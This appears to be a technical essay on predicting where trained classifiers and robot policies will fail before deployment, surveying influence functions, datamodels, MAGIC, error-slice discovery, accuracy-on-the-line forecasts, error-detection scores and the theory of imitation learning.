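The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. Both assumptions hold for regularised logistic regression, a classifier with one layer. Koh and Liang trained one on 55,000 handwritten digits, then retrained it with each of the 500 most influential images removed, one at a time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. They also tested a convolutional network with only 2,616 weights, whose training had not fully converged. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

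The researchers also traced a model's errors to specific training examples. They trained the model on records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had been readmitted. The researchers deleted 20 who had not, leaving 4 children, 3 of them readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these test children, the 4 training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients were a poor guide to the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature marking a patient as a child.

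This calculation started from a child the model had already misclassified, so it explained a known error. A forecaster could have computed the same scores before the model was used on new patients, but only if they had thought to check how it handled children.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang used influence to create errors. They trained the top layer of a network to tell dogs from fish, altered one of the 1,800 training images too slightly for anyone to notice, and retrained the layer. By choosing the alteration separately for each test image, they reversed 57% of 591 correct answers. Altering ten training images for each test image reversed all but one. Training only the top layer amounts to logistic regression, so the influence formula's assumptions held in this experiment.

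*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that estimates of a training example's influence were much less accurate in larger networks. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.87 in the small convolutional network but 0.22 in ResNet-50. Without weight decay, the small network's correlation fell to 0.35. The correlation also depended on the test input. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.36 for the image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a typical loss.

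On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the measurements used to check the estimates were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer on all 1.2 million images, its loss on one test image changed by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing a single training image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five causes. Three of them did most of the damage in the neural networks they studied:

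- Retraining usually starts from the original random weights, while the formula describes a small move from the trained ones.
- A deep network's Hessian often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant to its diagonal, which has the effect of penalising large moves.
- Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so part of what retraining measures is the effect of training for longer.

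The smaller errors came from treating a nonlinear response as linear and from approximating the inverse Hessian. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the influence estimates and the effects of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12. Bae and colleagues then compared the estimates with the effect of raising the loss on one example while keeping the weights and the other predictions close to their current values. This correlation was between 0.52 and 0.99. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate this second effect rather than the effect of retraining. That is a good reason to use them to find mislabelled images, but it doesn't help predict how a retrained network will behave.

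### Forecasts fitted to retrained networks

Researchers can also measure the effects of training examples instead of deriving them. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the training images. For every test image, they recorded each network's margin, which is its score for the right class minus its highest score for a wrong one. A negative margin is an error. They then fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, to the margins for that test image:

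predicted margin = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the training images i that the network received

Each θᵢ is the estimated contribution of one training image. The fit included a penalty that pushes many of these estimates to zero, since most training images should have little effect on the model's output for any one test image.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues then removed sets of 10 to 1,280 training images, chosen for instance by their similarity to the test image, and retrained. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.96. They also used datamodels to search for small sets of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image. Of 300 sampled test images, about half required removing at most 250 of the 50,000 training images, and a fifth required removing fewer than 40. For more than 90% of the sample, retraining without the chosen set produced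 the error.

These forecasts successfully predict errors on particular inputs, but for the average network trained on the reduced data, not for one trained from a particular seed. They also take a lot of computation. Even with small networks and small images, 300,000 training runs at 17 seconds each take one processor 59 days.

*TRAK* (2023) introduced an approximation that takes much less computation. It treats a trained network's output as a linear function of its weights near their final values. Each example's gradient then serves as its features, and the problem becomes a logistic regression, for which influence functions work well. The formula would still require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, as *DsDm* (2024) explains, so TRAK uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. It then averages the results over several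 trained networks.

Compressing the gradients can greatly reduce accuracy. In one test in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the approximation correctly identified the most influential example in 68% of cases with 1,350 numbers per gradient, but in only 26% with 450. Treating the model as linear did less harm, and preserved about three quarters or more of the lists of most influential examples. In *TRAK*'s own experiments, though, keeping more numbers per gradient raised accuracy only up to a point, after which accuracy fell.

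Researchers compare such methods using the linear datamodeling score. For one test input, they draw many random subsets of the training data, each missing, for example, 1% of the examples. They train a network on each subset and record its loss on the test input. The score is the rank correlation between these losses and the losses the method predicted, averaged over test inputs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for random guessing.

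If the losses and predictions roughly follow bell curves, a method that scores 0.25 correctly predicts which of two training sets will give the higher loss 58% of the time, and one that scores 0.96 does so 91% of the time.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a method can forecast errors. The score depends only on ranks, so predicted changes could be a hundred times too large and still score 1. A higher loss also doesn't always mean a wrong answer. With ten classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, a network is certainly right if its loss is below 0.69, because it then gives the right class a probability above one half, and certainly wrong if its loss is above 2.30, because that probability is then below one tenth. If the loss is between these values, the network could be right or wrong.

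### Differentiating through the whole training run

*MAGIC* starts by separating two kinds of error in a forecast. Averaged over random seeds,

squared error = (forecast − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between seeds

A better method can reduce the first term, but nothing computed from the data alone can reduce the second. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, who developed the method, therefore fix the starting weights, the order of the examples and every other random choice. The forecast is then about how one specific network would have turned out with different data. Its loss on a test input becomes an exact function f of the importance wᵢ of each training example, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is removed. The forecast is

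f(after removal) ≈ f(now) − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the removed examples

MAGIC still uses a first-order approximation, as the older methods do, but it computes the derivatives exactly for the training run as it happened. It doesn't need to invert a Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum.

The list 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 illustrates the calculation. θ starts at 0, and two gradient steps of size ½ on the average loss move it to 2 and then to 3. In the second step, the number 10 contributes ½ × (10 − 2)/5 = 0.8. In the first step it contributes ½ × (10 − 0)/5 = 1, but the second step halves any earlier change in θ, so only 0.5 remains. The derivative is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so the forecast for removing 10 is a change of −1.3. Repeating both steps with the importance of 10 set to zero gives θ = 1.6, an actual change of −1.4.

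For a deep network, an algorithm called REPLAY computes each training example's influence on the loss for one test input by working backwards through training. It starts with the gradient of that loss with respect to the final weights. At each training step, from last to first, it computes how much each example in the step contributed, then finds the gradient with respect to the weights before the step. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions. REPLAY needs the weights from every step, so it stores some and recomputes the rest. In practice, analyzing one test input takes three to five times as much computation as training the network.

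The derivative is only useful if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' importance changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in importance should then roughly double its effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so developers have to modify them. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the forecast then leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps.

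Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the data and retraining with the same seed. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC scored 0.96, while earlier methods, including TRAK and EK-FAC (which approximates the Hessian), scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the actual values, while the other methods' predictions were on the wrong scale.

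Part of the gap may arise because TRAK averages over networks to predict how a typical one would respond, while this test measured the response of one network with a fixed seed. But this difference alone can't easily explain such a large gap, and the low correlations that Basu et al. and Bae et al. found also point to errors in the older approximations.

MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data are removed, because the straight-line approximation gets worse further from the original training set. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) later reported scores for MAGIC on CIFAR-10 of 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model in a short fine-tuning run, the score stayed above 0.99 at both levels, so the size of the drop depends on the training run.

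### Many predictions for fewer runs

MAGIC takes as much compute as three to five training runs for each input, so applying it to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take as much as 30,000 to 50,000 runs. Chen and colleagues reduce the compute needed by spreading fewer replays over many test inputs.

The influences can be arranged in a table with a row for each test input and a column for each training example. MAGIC computes one row per replay. A single replay can also compute any weighted sum of rows, because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. If two photographs of frogs have almost identical rows, one replay that computes the sum of those rows is enough to estimate both.

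With 50 replays, Chen and colleagues compute 50 such sums and estimate each row by the closest combination of them. Finding that combination takes one extra forward pass through training per replay, so using a tenth of the replays requires somewhat more than a tenth of the computing.

MAGE and SPELL are two ways to choose the sums. MAGE is designed to minimise the total squared error over the whole table, while SPELL gives every test input equal weight. The results below are for 500 test inputs, with 1% of the training data removed. The table error is the size of the error relative to the size of the true table.

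| Method | Replays | Table error, CIFAR-10 | Score, CIFAR-10 | Score, language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

MAGE can reconstruct most of the table and still have a low score because the rows differ so much in size. In a larger test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the quarter with the largest influences accounted for 99.2% of the table's total squared size. With 500 replays, MAGE scored 0.92 on that quarter, as high as MAGIC, but only 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest influences. SPELL scored 0.76 on the quarter with the largest influences and 0.59 on the quarter with the smallest.

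MAGE's neglect of the small rows may matter less for forecasting errors than its average score suggests. Chen and colleagues found that a row's size closely follows the size of the gradient on its test input. Gradients are usually small when a network is confidently right, so the large rows probably belong to inputs on which the network is unsure or wrong, where a small change in the data is most likely to change the answer.

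Neither method comes close to MAGIC with these budgets. By the same bell-curve conversion, SPELL's score of 0.45 means it would pick the training set with the higher loss about 65% of the time, compared with 87% for MAGIC's 0.91.

### Where counterfactual forecasts stop

All these methods need someone to supply one or more test inputs, so a developer who never thinks of children, or of a low sun, will get no warning about them. *Concept Influence* (2026) also requires the behaviour of interest to be a differentiable function of the network's weights, such as the total loss over a chosen test set. Finding mislabelled training data is a partial exception. Koh and Liang scored each training email by its influence on the loss for that same email, without any test data, and used the scores to find wrong spam labels more efficiently than by checking the emails with the highest loss.

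The measured influence of training examples depends on which model behaviour is chosen, even when the calculation is exact. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier of clothing images for which they could compute influences accurately. Ranking the training images by their effect on the loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on the score for a class. The rankings also differed depending on whether an example was removed or given extra weight. A forecaster who wants to predict wrong answers should therefore choose a measure closely tied to them, such as the margin in a datamodel.

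Good scores on small random removals are weak evidence that a method can predict the effects of larger or more selective changes to the data. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 training images show a bird against the wrong background. Removing a random 1% of the images takes away about five of these, and their share of the data almost always stays between 4.95% and 5.05%. A method could predict the effects of such removals perfectly and still be wrong about what happens if developers remove all 500 or add photographs from a new camera. The evidence on selective removals is better for datamodels, because Ilyas, Park and colleagues tested them on sets chosen to have a large effect, but those sets were at most 2.6% of the data. None of these tests added a new kind of image.

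Inferring a describable failure mode from influential examples can also be hard. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence with a certain grammatical pattern from a language model's training text and retrained the model to confirm that it had learned the pattern from those sentences. They then checked whether three approximate influence methods would pick out the removed sentences, and ran a similar test with facts. On average the highest-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact itself. A developer who looked only at those examples could misjudge what the model had learned and which data it had learned it from.

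MAGIC's forecasts are precise because it fixes the training seed, but they apply only to the network trained from that seed. Networks trained from other seeds can behave differently, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did on pixelated photographs. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging forecasts over several seeds would predict the average outcome, though each extra seed adds another replay for every test input. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) discusses work that treats an example's influence as a random variable. Even if the average were known exactly, the forecast for one new network would have to be a range. If that range includes both right and wrong answers, it is impossible to tell from the training examples which the network will give.

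## Can a classifier's weak spots be found before deployment?

Data attribution only helps with test inputs that a developer has thought to supply. To look for other weak spots, the developer can run the trained network on thousands of labelled images from outside its training set and have a program search the mistakes for patterns. The developer can also estimate the network's accuracy in a new setting, or build a filter that flags doubtful answers as the network produces them.

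### Which groups of inputs will fail?

Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, first passes each labelled image through CLIP, a separate network trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns both images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. A photograph of a beaver and the words "a photo of a beaver" get similar embeddings.

Domino then sorts the images into clusters. It assumes that each cluster j has a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings z, its own mix of true labels y and its own mix of predictions ŷ, and it looks for the clusters that maximise

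Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

With γ = 0, Domino clusters images by their embeddings alone. A larger γ favours clusters whose images share the same kind of mistake, even if they look less alike. For a bird detector that has learned to respond to sky, one cluster might hold empty skies that the detector classified as "bird". To describe a cluster, Domino averages the cluster's embeddings, subtracts the average for its most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the remainder.

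To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems, each with a known weak group. The group was rare in the training data, was often mislabelled, or broke a correlation that the classifier could exploit. Domino identified 36% of these groups, about 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. It missed the rest even though the labelled data contained examples of them. On the correlation problems in photographs, Domino's clustering did worse than a crude baseline that sorts images only by true and predicted label.

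The choice of embedding matters too. With real trained classifiers, CLIP embeddings beat the classifier's own last-layer activations by nearly 15 points on precision-at-10, the share of a cluster's ten top-ranked images that belong to the weak group.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) use a simpler tool, a flat boundary fitted for each class in CLIP's embedding space to separate the images the network got right from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to this boundary runs from hard images to easy ones, so an image's position along it predicts how likely the network is to misclassify it. They score captions the same way, after subtracting the embedding of a generic caption such as "a photo of a person" so that the score reflects only the added detail. If the boundary also separates right from wrong answers on images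 that weren't used to fit it, the errors follow a consistent pattern.

In one experiment, a network classified faces as old or young after training on data in which most old faces were men and most young faces were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. In another, the researchers used 20 broad classes with five subclasses each and made one subclass per class rare in the training data, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The method ranked the caption for the rare subclass as the hardest of the five in 80% of the classes, compared with 20% for guessing.

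These results look much better than Domino's, but the tests were easier. The method had only five captions to choose from for each broad class, while Domino chose from thousands of phrases. The labelled faces were also balanced by age and gender, so the method had plenty of images of old women to learn from.

Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018), in *Fibres of Failure*, tested whether groups of errors recur, using handwritten digits with a quarter of the pixels flipped at random. They sorted a network's errors into about 40 groups and trained a simple classifier to recognise each group. When an image matched a group, they replaced the network's answer with the correct digit for that group. Accuracy on freshly corrupted images rose from 41.1% to 60.5%, so some of the errors were regular enough to correct. The test reused the same handwritten digits with new noise, and the gain would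 probably be smaller on new handwriting.

Newer methods have improved on Domino. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tested its method on 886 public problems from Domino's creators and reported higher precision than Domino for all three kinds of weak group. But precision doesn't measure how much of a weak group a method finds. A method that finds ten images from a weak group of 200 has perfect precision-at-10, although it has missed 95% of the group. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers seldom measure the share found because one method may split a group that another merges, so the result depends on how researchers match the groups. *CB-SLICE* adds a measure that covers the whole discovered group instead of its top ten images.

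A long list of weak groups may come from a few underlying problems. *HiBug2* (2025) used 20 matching images to improve a classifier's accuracy on one weak group, and accuracy also improved on other groups that shared some of its attributes.

Domino and the method of Jain and colleagues both use the network's predictions on separate labelled images, not the training data, so they can't find a cluster of errors that those images don't contain. Low-sun images are one in 10,000 inputs, so a labelled set would need about 100,000 images to include ten of them on average. A boundary fitted to other errors can still score an image from a missing group, but the score helps only if the network fails on that group for a similar reason.

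A search of the errors would also fail to reveal the collapsed-lung classifier's reliance on chest tubes if every labelled patient with a collapsed lung already had one. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security.

Unlabelled images from where the classifier will be used can help, but someone has to label some of them. Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, use a program to choose which ones. After each batch of labels, the program updates its estimate of the chance of error for similar images. It then selects a mixture of images with a high estimated chance of error and images unlike one another, to confirm known failure patterns while looking for new ones.

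### How accurate will the network be in new conditions?

Before installing a classifier, a hospital may care more about its overall error rate than about which groups it handles badly. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy in familiar conditions against its accuracy in new ones. They found that the first often predicts the second very closely.

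The points lie close to a straight line after a change of scale. Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is the probit, which turns an accuracy between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. The relation is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Suppose the slope a is 0.8 and the intercept b is −0.3. A familiar accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.645, and 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.3 = 1.016, which converts back to an accuracy of about 84.5%. On the same line, 90% becomes 76.6% and 99% becomes 94.1%.

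For CIFAR-10.2, a test set collected to resemble CIFAR-10, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation across 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years than the training data, it accounted for 98.4%. Older techniques such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks. Changing a network's size or training time, or training it on a random fraction of the data, moved the network along the line but not away from it.

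These percentages are high partly because the models ranged from poor to excellent. Two networks with equal accuracy in familiar conditions can still differ by a couple of points in new ones, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did on pixelated photographs. The bigger limitation is that fitting the line requires labelled images from the new conditions. A developer who has those images can measure the network's accuracy directly, so the line is mainly useful for forecasting the accuracy of the next network.

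Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to fit the line without those labels. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, whether right or wrong. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The simplest version of their method has four steps:

1. Run several networks on familiar images and on unlabelled images from the new conditions.
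2. For each pair of networks, compute the share of images on which they agree, separately for the two sets.
3. Convert the shares to probits and fit a line.
4. Put each network's familiar accuracy into the equation of that line to forecast its new accuracy.

A more accurate version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new images. The networks can be snapshots of a single network taken during training, although the forecasts are then somewhat worse.

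Baek and colleagues compared ALine-D with a method that needs only one network, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues presented in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar images below it equals the network's error rate on those images. The share of new images below the same threshold is the predicted error rate on the new images. Suppose a network gets 8% of familiar images wrong, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 8% of familiar images. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 21% of the new images, the predicted error rate is 21%.

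The table gives the average error of the two methods' accuracy forecasts, in percentage points.

| New conditions | ALine-D | Confidence threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNetV2, a rebuilt test set | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite images from later years | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 |
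| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 |

The forecasts for CIFAR-10.2 are off because the accuracy and agreement lines differ. The accuracy line has a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287, while the agreement line has a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. For a network with 95% familiar accuracy, the accuracy line gives 83.6% and the agreement line gives 87.6%.

Nobody has fully explained why the lines match. Baek and colleagues found the match only for neural networks, not for other kinds of model such as random forests.

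### When the line breaks

For the tissue slides, accuracy at a new hospital doesn't have a linear relationship with accuracy at familiar ones. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy on slides from a new one. The task is to say whether a slide contains tumour tissue, so 50% is no better than guessing. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

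Here the accuracy line accounted for only 26% of the variation and the agreement line for 23%. A developer without labels could have seen from the agreement line's poor fit that the method was unreliable. This check is the main advantage of Baek and colleagues' method over its rivals, which lack it.

But the check can give false reassurance. Suppose several networks rely on the background, which matches the label in 95% of familiar images but only 5% of new ones. The networks would agree with one another as often on the new images as on the familiar ones. The agreement line would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so it would predict 95% accuracy on the new images when the actual accuracy was 5%.

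A developer who chooses the network that is more accurate on familiar text may get the one that is less accurate when a shortcut reverses. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which discourages a network from using features whose relation to the label varies between parts of the training data. The paper tested three kinds of shortcut in each of three text datasets. In all nine cases, ordinary training was more accurate on familiar text, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but less accurate when the shortcut reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

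### Why no method works for every change

Better statistics can't remove this problem, because the same unlabelled images are compatible with different accuracies. Suppose that 20% of a hospital's patients are ill, and that a shadow appears on the scans of 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. A classifier that labels patients "ill" whenever their scans show a shadow is right 90% of the time.

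At a second hospital, half the scans show a shadow. One possible reason is that more patients there are ill, while the illness looks the same as before. In that case, half the patients must be ill, and the classifier is still right 90% of the time. Another possibility is that a shadow still means a 69% chance of illness, but shadows are more common. The classifier is then right only 83% of the time. It's impossible to tell from the scans alone which explanation is true, and if neither is, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

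Garg and colleagues prove that someone can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in new conditions only if their assumptions determine how labels depend on inputs in those conditions. This holds even if they know everything about the familiar data and the exact distribution of the new inputs. Anyone who could estimate the accuracy of every possible classifier could pick the best one, so estimating accuracy in general is as hard as learning the correct labels.

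*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the same reasoning to methods that output a set of possible classes instead of one. It constructs two situations with identical unlabelled data but different labels, so a method without labels must treat them alike. The argument does not rule out guarantees when a developer can justify an assumption that connects the old conditions to the new ones.

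Most methods make such an assumption. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), they commonly assume that the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. A faulty sensor can break this assumption, because the same reading may then come from a different object.

Recent papers have tested the methods in settings where their assumptions roughly hold. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a detector's error rate by comparing its outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. Most of the estimates were within 0.1 of the true rate, but an error of 0.1 is large for a detector that is meant to fail rarely. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without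 estimating their accuracy. Its best rank correlation was 0.943, which means that two adjacent models of the six were in the wrong order.

Unlike the radar method, which takes the mix of labels from the training data, ALine-D uses nothing from the training data directly. It needs labelled test images from familiar conditions, unlabelled images from the new conditions, and at least three networks. Someone must therefore collect images at the new hospital before making the forecast, but no doctor needs to label them.

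### Which answers are wrong?

The confidence threshold can give the right error rate even if the classifier is right about half the images below it, as long as the same number of errors fall above it. To decide which answers a person should check, a developer needs a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The usual score for predicting a classifier's errors is its own confidence, which is hard to beat but misses errors made with high confidence. Shin and Kim attribute part of this problem to the amount of information that confidence discards. ViT-B/16, a standard image classifier, represents each image by 768 numbers before its final layer, and confidence reduces them to one. Small changes to the 768 numbers affect confidence along only one direction in that space and leave it almost unchanged along the other 767, so an image can be unlike anything in the training data and still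 get a confident answer. The same is true of any single score, so the argument identifies changes that confidence could miss but doesn't prove that errors occur in those directions.

Earlier evidence suggested that a classifier's weak spots might be found before deployment. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) modelled how common each combination of internal features was in the training images. The classifier was more likely to mislabel test images with rare combinations. On ordinary test images, how rare an image's combination was predicted errors at best about as well as well-calibrated confidence did. It was much better for detecting adversarial examples, which confidence did not reliably catch.

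The difficulty is to find a measure that adds something to confidence. Shin and Kim found that comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with all training images, helped a lot when they used the distance alone. Most of that benefit disappeared when they combined the distance with confidence, because both measured how clearly the image belonged to one class. CANARY, their method from October 2026, therefore removes the main directions in which the features vary and uses what is left:

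1. Take the training images that the network classifies correctly, find the 512 directions in which their features vary most, and remove them. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions.
2. For a new image, measure the distance in the remaining dimensions to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class.
3. Compare the image with correctly classified validation images. Let m be the share whose confidence is no higher, and r the share whose distance is greater.
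4. Combine the two as w ln m + (1 − w) ln r, and treat a lower score as a sign of a likely error.

Suppose one image has m = 0.6 and r = 0.01, so the network is fairly confident but the image is very unusual for its class. Another has m = 0.2 and r = 0.5. With w = 0.7, the scores are −1.74 and −1.33, so CANARY rates the network's prediction for the first image as less reliable, even though the network is more confident about it. With w = 0.95, the scores are −0.72 and −1.56, and the order reverses. Shin and Kim choose w for each network using labelled images from familiar conditions. They chose 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence predicts its errors less well.

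CANARY seldom did worse than confidence, but its gains were small. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Network and test images | Confidence | CANARY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16, average of 77 shifts | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ViT-B/16, unusually hard photographs | 0.6842 | 0.6865 |
| EfficientNet-B4, average of 77 shifts | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |
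| EfficientNet-B4, ObjectNet | 0.8023 | 0.8197 |
| EfficientNet-B4, artistic renditions | 0.8133 | 0.8413 |

If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, these averages can be converted into the share of errors each score would catch. If a developer is willing to have a person check 20% of the right answers, confidence would catch 74.1% of ViT-B/16's errors and CANARY would catch 74.3%. For EfficientNet-B4, the figures would be 69.8% and 71.5%. Either score would miss more than a quarter of each model's errors.

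Before deployment, a developer can predict how much CANARY will help, because it helps most when confidence ranks familiar images poorly. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. Under shift, CANARY added 0.08 percentage points for the version whose confidence had an AUC of 0.878 on familiar images and 0.42 points for the version with an AUC of 0.865.

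CANARY uses the training data more directly than Domino or ALine-D, since it stores the features of the training images and compares every new image with them. It also needs labelled validation images, but no data from the new conditions in advance.

CANARY can't catch an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class, and shortcuts may produce this kind of error. For example, if a bird classifier relies on the background, it may represent a landbird in front of water much like the waterbirds it was trained on. Its confidence would be high and the distance small, so CANARY would treat the wrong answer as safe.

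## What changes when a network controls a robot?

When a network controls a robot, each action affects the observation on which the next action depends. Engineers call this closed-loop control. If the policy makes a mistake, the robot ends up somewhere else, and the next camera image shows the view from there. A classifier that mistakes a landbird for a waterbird still receives the same next photograph.

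In behaviour cloning, a policy learns from observations that resulted from the demonstrator's actions, but when it controls the robot, its observations result from its own actions. A policy that steers slightly differently from the demonstrator can drift into positions that the demonstrations never show, causing a distribution shift even if the room, lighting and objects stay the same.

### How small errors add up

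Suppose a task has T = 100 steps and the policy has a chance ε of 1% of making a mistake at each one. If the robot always gets straight back on course, mistakes affect one step per run on average. If the first mistake spoils every later step, then step t is lost whenever any of the first t steps contains a mistake. The expected number of lost steps is

Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], summed over t from 1 to T

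which comes to about 37.

| Steps in the task | Chance of a mistake per step | Steps lost, separate mistakes | Steps lost, first mistake spoils the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 18.8 |

When mistakes are rare, the last column is close to εT²/2, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the loss. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that behaviour cloning has a worst case of this kind. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the demonstrator on a share ε of the demonstrator's own observations, then

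cost of the policy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

Losses do grow this fast on some tasks, but the bound is a worst case. For 100 steps with a 1% error rate, it allows an extra loss of 100, which is the most any policy could incur.

### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, changed the training data to avoid the quadratic growth. Their method, DAgger, works in rounds:

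1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the observations it meets.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action at each of those observations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

The error rate ε is now measured on the observations that arise when the policy itself acts. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The policy's extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε. If u = 2 and the error rate is 1%, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 2. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

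In a racing game, a controller trained only on a person's laps kept falling off the track. More laps didn't help, because they were all alike and seldom showed how to recover. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, and the policy trained to imitate it often got stuck against one. Someone who looked through the demonstrations could have noticed that none showed how to get unstuck, but couldn't have told how often the policy would get stuck.

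DAgger collects new observations by letting a flawed policy act, which is easy in a video game but dangerous in a car. It also requires a demonstrator who can label those observations.

### Must errors grow with the length of the task?

More recent theory gives two apparently opposite answers. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that plain behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth. They train with the logarithmic loss, which is −log of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and training chooses from a finite set of N policies that includes the demonstrator's. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

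shortfall in reward ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 1,000. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T and so does the bound, but only linearly.

The proof counts runs instead of steps. Until their first disagreement, the policy and the demonstrator see the same things. The chance that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whether the policy or the demonstrator is in control, and a run with a disagreement can lose at most R. In the example with a 1% error rate, 63% of the runs contain at least one mistake. With a fixed error rate per step, that percentage can rise with the length of the task, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the percentage directly.

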